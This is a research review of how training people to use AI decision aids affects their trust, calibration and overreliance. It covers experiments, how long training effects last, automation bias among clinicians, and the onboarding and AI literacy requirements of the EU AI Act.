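- Positive examples: two predictions in which the AI was confident.
- Negative examples: two predictions in which it was unconfident.
- Full disclosure: one example of each kind.
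- Limitations: the same as full disclosure, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's output, even though the lesion was the same.

They also randomly assigned each participant to one of five sets of 15 cases. Every set included both correct and incorrect predictions, but the AI's accuracy varied between sets. For each case, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. Participants with the best accuracy estimates could win a bonus.

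Positive and negative examples produced no detectable difference in people's judgments. One reason may be that two more examples added little, since everyone, including the low-information group, could look through sample predictions before starting, and people typically clicked through them 13 times.

Surprisingly, describing the AI's limitations raised people's trust in its predictions. On average, the limitations group gave the predictions a trust rating of about 73, compared with 67 in the low-information group, and their estimates of the AI's accuracy were also about 6 points higher. Perhaps the frank description made the system seem more honest. There was no such effect on a general questionnaire about trust in the AI once the researchers adjusted for differences that existed before the onboarding, such as how readily people trust AI in general.

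This version of the onboarding also gave people little they could apply. They learned that altering a photograph could change the AI's output, but this didn't help them recognise which of the 15 predictions were wrong.

### Did the cases matter more than the onboarding?

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people met had more influence than the onboarding. They base this on how much of the variation between people each one accounted for. They did the calculation once for the ratings themselves and once for user calibration, which they measured as the distance between a person's ratings and various measures of the AI's performance:

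| | Ratings: case set | Ratings: onboarding | Calibration: case set | Calibration: onboarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trust questionnaire | 0.2% | 2.4% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Trust in each prediction | 6.4% | 5.4% | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| Estimated accuracy of each prediction | 6.8% | 5.0% | 33.1% | 3.1% |

In the calibration columns, the case sets appear to matter far more than the onboarding, partly because of how the researchers defined calibration. Suppose everyone rates every prediction 70. If the AI is right on 60% of one set and 90% of another, people's ratings will be off by 10 points on the first set and 20 on the second. The case set would then explain all the variation in calibration, even though nobody had paid attention to the cases.

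Ventura and colleagues interpret the high percentages as a sign that people noticed differences in the AI's performance. But if people had tracked its performance well, their ratings would have been about equally close to it in every case set, and the case set would have explained very little. The ratings themselves are a fairer test. For judgments about single predictions, the case sets and the onboarding had similarly small effects.

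People also showed no sign of becoming better calibrated over the 15 cases. However, the researchers couldn't get their statistical models of calibration over time to work, so they could track only the trust ratings, which fell by about 3 points from the first case to the last. This decline was no longer significant once they accounted for the onboarding.

It is not surprising that calibration didn't improve, because participants never found out which predictions were correct. They could compare the AI's scores with the photograph and the checklist, but most had no medical training and couldn't tell whether a confident prediction was wrong. Li and Steyvers's participants learned the correct answer after every case and improved by 24 to 32 points over 50 trials.

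The experiment also measured only what people thought of the predictions. They never had to decide whether a lesion was dangerous, so we don't know whether the onboarding or the cases would have changed their decisions. Their answers to the three questions about each case were strongly correlated (0.87 to 0.93), which suggests that they didn't clearly distinguish trusting a prediction from thinking it was accurate.

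### Measuring what changes with use

An experiment comparing training with simply using the AI has to follow people long enough to see what they learn from use. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 trials of people making decisions with an algorithm's help. Only 51 examined whether the algorithm's effect changed with repeated use or persisted after people lost access to it. In the median trial, each person made 28 decisions. Over that many decisions, 57% of users would see none of the AI's errors in the weak region described above.

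Wang and Baiocchi separate several effects that most trials mix together. Suppose people with different histories had these levels of accuracy on their 50th case:

| History | Accuracy on case 50 |
|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 75% |
| Have the AI for the first time on this case | 72% |
| Have had the AI on every case | 80% |
| Had the AI on the first 49 cases but not on this one | 73% |

The immediate effect of the AI is 72 − 75 = −3 points, so new users do slightly worse with it than without it. The habituation effect, which comes from having used the AI before, is 80 − 72 = +8 points. These add up to an overall effect of +5 points. The skilling effect is 73 − 75 = −2 points, so people who have used the AI do slightly worse without it than people who never had it.

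In this example, the AI does more harm than good at first because users haven't yet learned to use it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend realistic training in such cases, so that people get through this period before they make real decisions. If the AI helped at first but became less useful over time, they would instead suggest regular refresher sessions aimed at whichever problem had developed, such as users following the AI without thinking or ignoring it.

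To measure all these effects, they propose randomly assigning people to always have the AI, never have it, start using it at different points, or stop using it at different points. Many trials instead decide at random, case by case, whether to show the AI's advice. These trials can misestimate the AI's effect when using it changes how people make decisions, because each person sees the advice on only some of their cases. If people gradually come to overrely on the AI, for instance, they will do so more slowly in the trial than in a workplace where the AI is always on.

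The new design's drawback is that fewer people contribute to each comparison. In one simulation, people became more likely to follow the AI over time. The new design estimated the AI's overall effect more accurately than case-by-case assignment only when the trial had at least about 175 participants if that change was strong, or about 3,700 if it was weak. The median trial in the review had 89 participants.

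This design varies when people have the AI but not whether they receive training. A researcher could randomly assign half the people on each schedule to take a course before they first use the AI. Untrained users will eventually catch up if the course only teaches people sooner what they would learn by using the AI, but they will stay behind if it teaches something they wouldn't discover for themselves, such as a rare type of case that the AI handles poorly.

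Researchers could also judge the course's value by counting how many cases untrained users need to catch up with trained ones. If the course takes as long as 20 ordinary cases and untrained users need 200 to catch up, training is the better use of their time. If they need only ten, they might as well start using the AI, as long as mistakes on those ten cases do no serious harm.

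## How long do the effects last?

Nobody knows how long the effects of onboarding for an AI aid last, because researchers have almost always tested people within minutes of teaching them. Some training in related fields still helps after two or three months, but much of it teaches general habits of thinking, whereas onboarding teaches facts about one system, which its developer may change.

In most of the experiments described so far, the test came in the same session as the training and was short:

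| Training | Test |
|---|---|
| Feedback on a model's answers about photographs | 50 images |
| Tutorials on fake reviews | 20 reviews |
| Nine chosen examples, with rules written by the learner | 15 questions |
| IntegrAI's lessons | 20 images or 15 questions |
| Debugging an AI's advice | 10 reviews |
| Tutorial on one's own mistakes in logic questions | 6 questions |
| Feedback on one's own confidence | 20 profiles |

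People who had taken Mozannar and colleagues' traffic-light lessons spent about 6 seconds on each image, so their 5-point gain in accuracy was measured over about two minutes of work. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) criticizes research on AI-assisted decisions more generally for relying mostly on single sessions, which can't show whether an effect persists. Some researchers have followed people for longer, but they studied use of the AI rather than a course taken beforehand. Riedl and Bogert, for example, tracked how chess players used an AI's feedback.

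Two searches of arXiv, a preprint server, and one of PubMed, a database of medical research, found no study that taught people about an AI decision aid and tested them again after a break of days, weeks or months. Three searches could easily have missed such a study. Of the experiments described earlier, Barg-Walkow and Rogers's is the closest. It lasted up to four days, but participants were only given a figure for the aid's reliability, and they kept using the aid throughout.

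### Forgetting, experience and updates

Suppose a doctor has learned to follow the X-ray aid for adults and her own judgment for children, which makes her 85% accurate. This benefit could disappear in three ways.

She could forget the lesson. If she went back to following the aid every time, her accuracy would fall to 77.5%.

She could also remember the lesson but give more weight to what she has seen since. If the aid happened to do well on the last few children's images, she might decide that the warning was exaggerated. In the speed-dating experiments, one screen of results was enough to shrink the effect of a stated accuracy figure. But experience can also correct a lesson that was wrong.

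Finally, training could become harmful if the developer updates the aid. Suppose the aid's accuracy on children's images rises from 60% to 90%, and nothing else changes. The doctor who follows her training is still 85% accurate, but an untrained colleague who always follows the aid is now 92.5% accurate, and the doctor will stay at this disadvantage for as long as she remembers and follows her training.

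A lesson can also go out of date because the user changes. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged possible misinformation with an AI's help in three sessions over four weeks. The AI made them much more accurate while they used it, but by week 4 their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen 15.3 points. If the doctor's own accuracy on children's images fell from 75% to below 60%, she should start following even the original aid on those images.

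### What drivers remember about their cars

The closest evidence on how long people remember facts about a particular kind of automation comes from driving. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and slows down for the car ahead, and lane-keeping assistance helps with the steering. Drivers need to know where both systems are weak. For example, cruise control may miss a motorcycle or a stationary car, and lane keeping may fail in fog. But unlike a decision aid, which only advises, these systems act on their own unless the driver intervenes. Drivers also usually see at once when something has gone wrong.

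Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions*, trained 36 middle-aged and older drivers who had never used either system. Twelve read extracts from owners' manuals, twelve read a summary on a tablet that stressed the systems' limits, and twelve practised eight difficult situations in a simulator. They all took a quiz before the training, immediately after it, and again within a week. These are the gains over the first quiz, in percentage points, from the researchers' statistical models:

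| Training | True/false, right after | True/false, within a week | Multiple choice, right after | Multiple choice, within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' manuals | 28 | 25 | 49 | 46 |
| Tablet summary | 18 | 21 | 67 | 60 |
| Simulator | 11 | 17 | 40 | 42 |

Scores on the last two quizzes didn't differ significantly. For the group that read manuals, the effect on true/false questions was very large both right after training (1.43 standard deviations) and within a week (1.28).

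This doesn't test memory alone, though, because drivers took the last quiz right after driving a real car with both systems for about 37 minutes, while an experimenter sat beside them and answered questions. The simulator group's true/false scores rose between the last two quizzes, so people probably learned something on the drive or from repeating the quiz. The study also had no untrained group.

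With longer use, people may lose what they learned in training about rare failures, which is worrying because onboarding is most useful for teaching these. In an experiment by Beggiato and colleagues, 15 drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control drove the same route ten times over two months. Their understanding improved quickly and then levelled off, but they became less aware of the limits they had never run into. They may have forgotten those limits, or concluded from many uneventful trips that the limits weren't real.

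*An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) followed people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. They took the same test six times over six months, and 37 of the 39 finished. Scores on questions about the system's limits rose from 58% to 66%, which was not quite statistically significant. The owners' confidence in their answers rose much more clearly, from 71% to 84%. At the end, 12 of the 37 were highly confident despite averaging only 67% on the whole test.

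*Longer-term exposure vs training*, by Carney, Gaspar and Horrey, compares drivers who had owned a car with a cruise control system for six months with drivers from the researchers' earlier study who knew the system well. It concludes that six months of ownership didn't bring people up to the level of those who had received a short but extensive introduction. In a simulator, the drivers from the earlier study also reacted faster to a slow motorcycle that the cruise control ignored, though not significantly faster in two other difficult situations. But the researchers had formed the earlier group by screening as well as training, so its members may have understood such systems better to begin with.

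The events people encounter while using a system seem to matter more than how long they use it. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS*, drivers who encountered only routine events needed four sessions to understand the system as well as others did after one session with more varied events.

### Training that still helped after months

Courses on reasoning provide better evidence over longer periods. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues tested whether a single training session could reduce biases such as confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks. People either watched a 30-minute video or played a detective game for about an hour. The game gave them more practice, along with feedback on their own biased decisions.

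In the first experiment, 243 people completed the training and 196 of them took a follow-up test eight weeks later. In the second, which covered different biases, 192 of 238 people returned after twelve weeks. About 19% dropped out each time. The researchers measured both how biased people's answers were and how well they could recognise each bias and tell it from the others:

| | Fall in bias, right after | Fall in bias, follow-up | Gain in recognising biases, right after | Gain in recognising biases, follow-up |
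|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game, 8 weeks | 46% | 35% | 23 points | 12 points |
| Video, 8 weeks | 19% | 20% | 34 points | 15 points |
| Game, 12 weeks | 32% | 24% | 27 points | 15 points |
| Video, 12 weeks | 26% | 19% | 35 points | 13 points |

The game's effect on bias was still large after two or three months, though it had fallen from 1.68 to 1.11 standard deviations in the first experiment and from 1.74 to 1.16 in the second. The video's effect fell from 0.69 to 0.66 in the first experiment and from 1.75 to 1.07 in the second.

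People kept about three-quarters or more of the improvement in their answers, but only about half or less of the improvement in recognising biases. Recognising biases is closer to what onboarding requires, because a doctor who has learned which kinds of cases an AI handles badly must recognise such a case before the lesson can help her. If this knowledge fades as fast as knowledge of biases did, users could forget half of what an AI course taught them within two months.

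Neither experiment had an untrained group, and people took a similar test three times, so some of the lasting improvement may have come from taking the tests. Repeated testing can't explain why the game group was still less biased than the video group after eight weeks, because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. After twelve weeks the difference was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

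These results are also better than usual. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop et al., 2026) describes the typical benefit of such training as modest and lasting a few weeks. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) reports that the benefits of training people to resist false claims faded within weeks or months wherever researchers measured how long they lasted, with one exception. People who had learned a set of rules for judging claims about medical treatments, either in school lessons or from a podcast, still benefited a year later.

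The best example of training whose effects lasted through months of real work comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers estimated the chance of events such as a Russian missile test before a given date. The project randomly assigned some of them to a probability course of less than an hour, which taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened.

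Mellers et al. found that trained forecasters' error scores were 6% to 12% lower than those of untrained forecasters in each of four forecasting seasons, which lasted about nine months each. The advantage appeared at both the beginning and the end of each season. They also found that the training made people's probabilities match actual frequencies better and helped them separate events that happened from events that didn't.

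Good results over four seasons don't show that the effects of an hour of training last four years, because the project revised the course every year and returning forecasters stayed in the same group. The analysis also left out people who had attempted 30 questions or fewer. The benefit may not depend entirely on remembering the course. In the first season, trained forecasters made more forecasts per question, which accounted for part of their advantage. The course may have started a habit of revising forecasts, which could then have continued on its own.

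Unlike any of the onboarding experiments described so far, the tournament combined an untrained group with months of follow-up and real use in between. But the forecasters could see their scores and ranking, while many users of AI aids never find out whether they or the aid was right. The forecasters also learned methods that apply to almost any question and don't go out of date, whereas a lesson such as "this aid is weak on children's images" applies only to one version of one aid.

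### Refreshers

A refresher can restore a benefit only if it addresses the reason the benefit faded. Keeping written rules on the screen helps users who forget them, but not users who have stopped believing them. In the experiment on Wikipedia questions, people who had their own accurate rules in front of them still let the AI answer about 47% of the questions it got wrong. This was minutes after the lesson, so forgetting is very unlikely to be the reason.

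IntegrAI's course repeats every lesson a person got wrong, but at the end of the same session. Everyone who took the course got these repeats, so the experiment can't show whether they helped. A developer could easily move them to the following week and compare the results.

The driving research suggests that refreshers should concentrate on failures that users haven't met recently. The aid's records could show which these are. If a doctor hasn't seen the aid misread a child's X-ray for two months, she could work through several past children's X-rays with the answers, including some that the aid got right. *Verification Learning Theory* cites older research showing that learning carries over best when practice demands the same kind of thinking as the later test. The doctor should therefore judge the cases on her usual screen rather than just reread the rule.

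After an update to the aid, a refresher has to replace old lessons. A developer can start by running the new version on the cases used to build the course and comparing its accuracy in each region with the old version's. Users need to hear about the regions where the best action has changed, including those where they should now follow the aid. Repeating the original course could do harm. For example, most of the lessons about GPT-3.5's weak spots in maths no longer applied to GPT-4o.

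None of the onboarding experiments described so far compared people who got a later refresher with people who didn't, or retrained people after the AI was updated. Wang and Baiocchi's trial design tracks how people change as they use an algorithm, but they assume that the algorithm stays the same.

### How to test retention

An experiment could separate forgetting from the effects of experience by randomly assigning people to four groups:

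| | Uses the aid at work for three months | Doesn't use the aid for three months |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the course | Forgetting and experience both act on the lessons | Only forgetting acts on the lessons |
| Spends the same time on ordinary cases with answers | Learns from use alone | Gives the baseline |

Everyone would then judge new cases with the aid. Comparing trained and untrained people who hadn't used it before would show how much of the course's effect remains after forgetting. The same comparison among people who had used it would show how much the course still helps in practice. If the trained users' advantage had disappeared, the researchers would need to check whether the trained users had got worse or the untrained ones had caught up. If the untrained users had caught up, the course would still have prevented errors in the meantime.

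A short quiz after the cases would help to explain any decline by showing whether users have forgotten where the aid is weak. If they remember but follow its advice there anyway, reminding them probably won't help.

The researchers should also test people immediately after the course, but an early test is itself a form of practice. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a plan for similar experiments, deals with this by having a randomly chosen part of each group skip the immediate test. It suggests a delayed test after 7 to 14 days, and adds that a test after one week can't establish effects over months. An onboarding study could test people after two weeks and again after three months.

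Such a study would have to be larger than the existing ones. In the traffic-light experiment, the course raised accuracy by 5.4 points, and people's scores had a standard deviation of about 9 points. If half of that gain lasted, researchers would need about 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To allow for a fifth of participants dropping out, they would have to recruit about 220 per group, or 880 in total. A longer test would require fewer people, because chance alone would produce nearly all the variation in scores on a 20-image test. With 80 images per person, fewer than half as many people might be enough.

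The aid should stay the same until the three-month test. The researchers could then update the aid, give a random half of the trained users a short lesson on what had changed, and test everyone again. The users who didn't get the lesson would show how much harm outdated training does and how long people take to notice that their training no longer applies.

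## What training do professionals get, and what does the law require?

EU law requires organisations to take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI, but it doesn't require evidence that training leads to better decisions. There is little such evidence for professionals, because most onboarding experiments have used students or online volunteers.

### What experts need to know besides accuracy

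In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) asked 21 pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, what they wanted to know when first introduced to a diagnostic AI. The interviews took place before, during and after the pathologists saw an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. The researchers started from the view that people need more than accurate predictions to work well with an AI.

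Prostate cancer is a good example of why. Pathologists grade the cancer by how abnormal the tissue looks, and they sometimes disagree. An AI that grades with "90% accuracy" agrees with somebody's grades 90% of the time, and a pathologist needs to know whose. If the AI learned from specialists who give borderline samples the higher grade, and she gives them the lower one, she and the AI would disagree on every borderline sample, and she couldn't use its accuracy to decide who was right. She would also need to know whether the developers had tuned the AI to avoid missing aggressive cancers. If they had, it would raise more false alarms, and she should treat its high grades with more caution than its low ones.

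*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, by Cai, Winter and colleagues, describes how Google developed training materials for an AI that helps to grade prostate cancer. Developing the materials changed the team's understanding of what users required. This makes sense, because a team has to find out when its aid fails before it can explain this to users. Experiments on users would miss this benefit. But the paper doesn't show whether pathologists who study the materials make better diagnoses.

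Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, also interviewed 12 health professionals and 4 students to improve the onboarding materials for an AI used in stroke rehabilitation. Interviews are a good way to learn which questions users have, but a poor way to find out which training works, because people can misjudge how well training works, as they did with the fake-review tutorials.

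### When the recorded outcome is the wrong target

Training needs cases with known answers, but in some professions the recorded outcome isn't what the professional is trying to judge. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) discusses this gap. A child welfare worker wants to know whether a child is in danger. Agency records don't show this directly, so a developer might train an AI to predict something they do show, such as whether the agency later removed the child from home.

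Here are 100 invented cases:

| | Child in danger | Child not in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Agency later removed the child | 12 | 6 |
| Agency did not remove the child | 8 | 74 |

Suppose one worker judges danger perfectly. If her judgments are scored against the removals, she gets only 86 of 100 cases right. A colleague who copies an AI that predicts removals perfectly scores 100, although he misses eight children in danger and wrongly flags six who are safe. A course that used removals as the correct answers would teach the first worker to follow the AI in the 14 cases where copying it means misjudging the danger.

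The measures of reliance would also be wrong, because a researcher would record underreliance each time the worker rightly overruled the AI. The recorded outcome may also depend on the worker's decision, because an agency that doesn't investigate a family is less likely to find a reason to remove the child.

Kawakami and colleagues (2023) proposed "training towards critical use" for child welfare, where accuracy against the recorded outcome is a poor standard. Trainers could avoid relying on that outcome by asking workers what they know about a family that the AI doesn't, and whether it should change their decision. Experienced colleagues could then judge the reasoning. But experienced workers may share the same mistaken habits, and an AI is useful partly because it can detect patterns they miss. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* therefore recommends explaining to caseworkers the factors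 behind a prediction that conflict with their usual practice.

### Do professionals notice wrong advice?

Expertise protects people from an AI's mistakes, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. For each one, the radiologists saw a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammograms. They believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were all correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that radiologists put in the right category:

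| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists' results are about what we would see if they had accepted four out of five suggestions, regardless of whether the suggestions were right. If the same rates applied to the last 40 mammograms, these radiologists were right on about 62% of them, while accepting every suggestion would have given 70%. They followed most of the wrong suggestions and still rejected some of the right ones. The very experienced radiologists did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but they still chose the wrong category in more than half of those cases.

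The ten correct suggestions at the start were meant to make the AI seem credible, and they gave the radiologists a false impression of its accuracy. An AI that is wrong 30% of the time has only a 3% chance of getting ten in a row right. A sales demonstration that shows only successes could mislead a hospital's staff in the same way. However, Dratsch and colleagues didn't compare trained with untrained radiologists, and their AI's 30% error rate may be much higher than a real product's.

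Other studies support this. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when an aid suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. They were somewhat more confident with the aid than without it (p = 0.058), but their confidence didn't depend on whether the aid was right. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists on written breast-imaging cases. The more senior trainees had about 0.09 times the juniors' odds of automation bias, so if a junior had a 50% chance of going along with a bad estimate, a senior would have about an 8% chance. The study had only about 20 trainees, so the true difference could be much smaller.

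### Would training on the aid help them?

All these comparisons are between people with more and less clinical experience. To learn whether onboarding helps, researchers would have to train some professionals on a particular aid and compare their decisions with those of untrained colleagues. One search of the medical literature found no such trial from 2025 or 2026, but it could easily have missed one.

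Some large studies measure doctors' opinions of AI aids. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) gave 420 US physicians written scenarios about an AI aid, varied how much the physicians learned about it, and measured their confidence and how effective they thought the aid was. This can show whether information makes an aid more appealing, but not whether it helps doctors recognise bad advice.

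We therefore have to guess how far the results from volunteers apply to professionals. Some gains would probably be smaller for professionals. The traffic-light lessons may have worked partly by giving people practice at spotting blurred lights, and a radiologist who has read thousands of scans would probably learn little from ten more. But clinicians can often check an AI's advice against an examination or another test, as the spacecraft students could check theirs against the cabin's readings, so practice with wrong advice might help clinicians more than it helped people judging hotel reviews, who had nothing to check the advice against.

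*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends this kind of practice for clinicians who treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its suggestions include simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, and a pause whenever the AI conflicts with what the clinician finds at the bedside. These suggestions are sensible, but the paper doesn't report results for them.

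The review also advises clinicians to make their own assessment before seeing the AI's. However, in the student drop-out experiment described at the start, asking people for a first answer increased overreliance. The same may not happen with doctors, but hospitals have reason to test the routine before requiring it.

### What the EU requires of all organisations

The EU AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It places duties on providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and on deployers, which use them in their work. A company that sells a credit-scoring aid is a provider, and the bank that uses it is a deployer. The Act has strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, and a few rules that apply more widely.

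Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, applies to providers and deployers of any AI system. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

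In July 2026 the EU weakened this duty through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new wording. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and the Act states that they needn't guarantee a particular level for any individual. The measures must still take account of what staff already know, how they will use the AI and whom it will affect.

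According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers made the change because they concluded that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and was a particular burden on small ones. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply.

The change may matter less in practice than the wording suggests. The European Commission had already said in 2025 guidance that Article 4 did not oblige employers to measure their staff's knowledge, so an organisation could comply with either version without testing anyone. The law firm Ropes & Gray reported that the Commission expected regulators to begin enforcing Article 4 on 3 August 2026, a week after the softer wording took effect. It was less clear whether regulators could penalise earlier failures.

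According to *AI literacy*, by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the law doesn't require standard courses, certificates or an AI officer. But a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. The regulator therefore recommends recording what each course covered, how long it lasted and who took part. It also recommends checking regularly whether training has met its objectives, and offering refreshers when systems change.

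### What a high-risk aid's instructions must contain

For high-risk systems, the Act comes much closer to requiring onboarding about a particular aid. Providers must supply instructions for use, and the European Commission's text of *Article 13* lists what these must include. The table compares that list with what a user needs to know:

| What the user needs | What Article 13 requires |
|---|---|
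| Overall accuracy | Required |
| Conditions that affect accuracy | Required if known and foreseeable |
| Accuracy for particular groups of people | Required "when appropriate" |
| Accuracy at each confidence score | Not listed, but could count as help with interpreting the output |
| The user's own accuracy | Not listed |
| Practice cases | Not listed |

A provider that followed this list for the X-ray aid would have to state the aid's overall accuracy and probably its lower accuracy on children's images. The doctor would still have no figure for her own accuracy to compare with these.

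Article 13 also requires the instructions to state how accurate the system is, but not how accurate people are when they use it. People working with an AI can be less accurate than the AI alone, as the inexperienced radiologists apparently were. The instructions are for the deployer, which is usually an organisation. A hospital, for example, still has to turn them into something its doctors can remember and use.

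The instructions must describe any changes to the system that the provider planned from the start, along with maintenance such as software updates. This could help a hospital spot when its training is about to go out of date, but Article 13 doesn't require anyone to retrain the doctors.

### Awareness of overreliance

Providers must also make it possible for people to oversee high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output and overrule it. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output.

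Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), who study the legal implications of this clause, note that it requires providers to enable awareness. A provider might try to do that with a paragraph in the manual. The spacecraft experiment gives little reason to think this would change what people do, since most students who had only been warned still overlooked the first fault their aid missed.

Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, and a regulator could reasonably decide that a general warning doesn't achieve this. But the article requires this only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", which gives providers a lot of discretion.

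Article 14's clause on automation bias also covers only overreliance. The article has no matching clause on underreliance, although rejecting good advice harms patients and loan applicants too. A course could make overseers fully aware of automation bias by making them suspicious of all AI advice, without making their decisions any more accurate.

For systems that identify people remotely, such as by face recognition, the Act requires more than awareness. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border control. If each person wrongly accepted 30% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 9% of them. Their mistakes probably won't be independent if both have seen the system's answer, so the protection may be much weaker.

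### When the high-risk rules start

The Omnibus also delayed the high-risk rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), they now apply in two stages:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy, any AI system | 2 February 2025, with softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Instructions and oversight, high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
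| Instructions and oversight, high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate | 2 August 2028 |

The loan officer's bank can therefore expect proper instructions for a credit-scoring aid by the end of 2027. The rules for regulated products could still change. Osborne Clarke's comparison shows that the Commission can limit duties such as those in Articles 13 and 14 where other EU laws already give at least equal protection. It has until August 2027 to specify where.

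According to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026), deployers of high-risk systems must also train the staff who operate them, and the Omnibus left that duty in place.

### What organisations teach, and whether anyone checks

Velasco and colleagues found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, meets the requirements of Article 4. They suggest three reasons. Companies mostly train people to be productive with AI, while the law is meant to ensure they understand how it fails. Nobody accredits the courses, so sellers have little incentive to test whether participants learn anything. Most tests of AI literacy are also meant for students or the general public, not for people who oversee a particular system at work.

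The largest programmes are very general, so a doctor would not learn from them that her X-ray aid is weak on children's images. Finland's free online course *Elements of AI* teaches basic concepts, and more than a million people worldwide have completed it. The UK government aims to train 10 million workers by 2030. Its AI Skills Hub offers short courses developed by industry, with a digital badge for those who finish. The hub assesses the courses against a national benchmark, but a course can cover everything on the benchmark without changing anyone's decisions.

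Velasco and colleagues propose matching the training to the job. Everyone in an organisation would learn the basics. People who use AI in their work would also learn how their own systems fail and how to check the output. People who oversee high-risk systems would have to pass a documented assessment of their competence. The organisation would repeat that assessment at least once a year and whenever the system changed, which would help with outdated lessons.

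A quiz on automation bias would show only that people know what it is. To find out whether they can resist it, an employer would have to give them past cases with the aid's advice, some of it wrong, and measure both overreliance and underreliance. Velasco and colleagues say that nobody has validated a way to measure whether such training works. They advise against certificates until someone does, because a certificate would make untested courses look rigorous.
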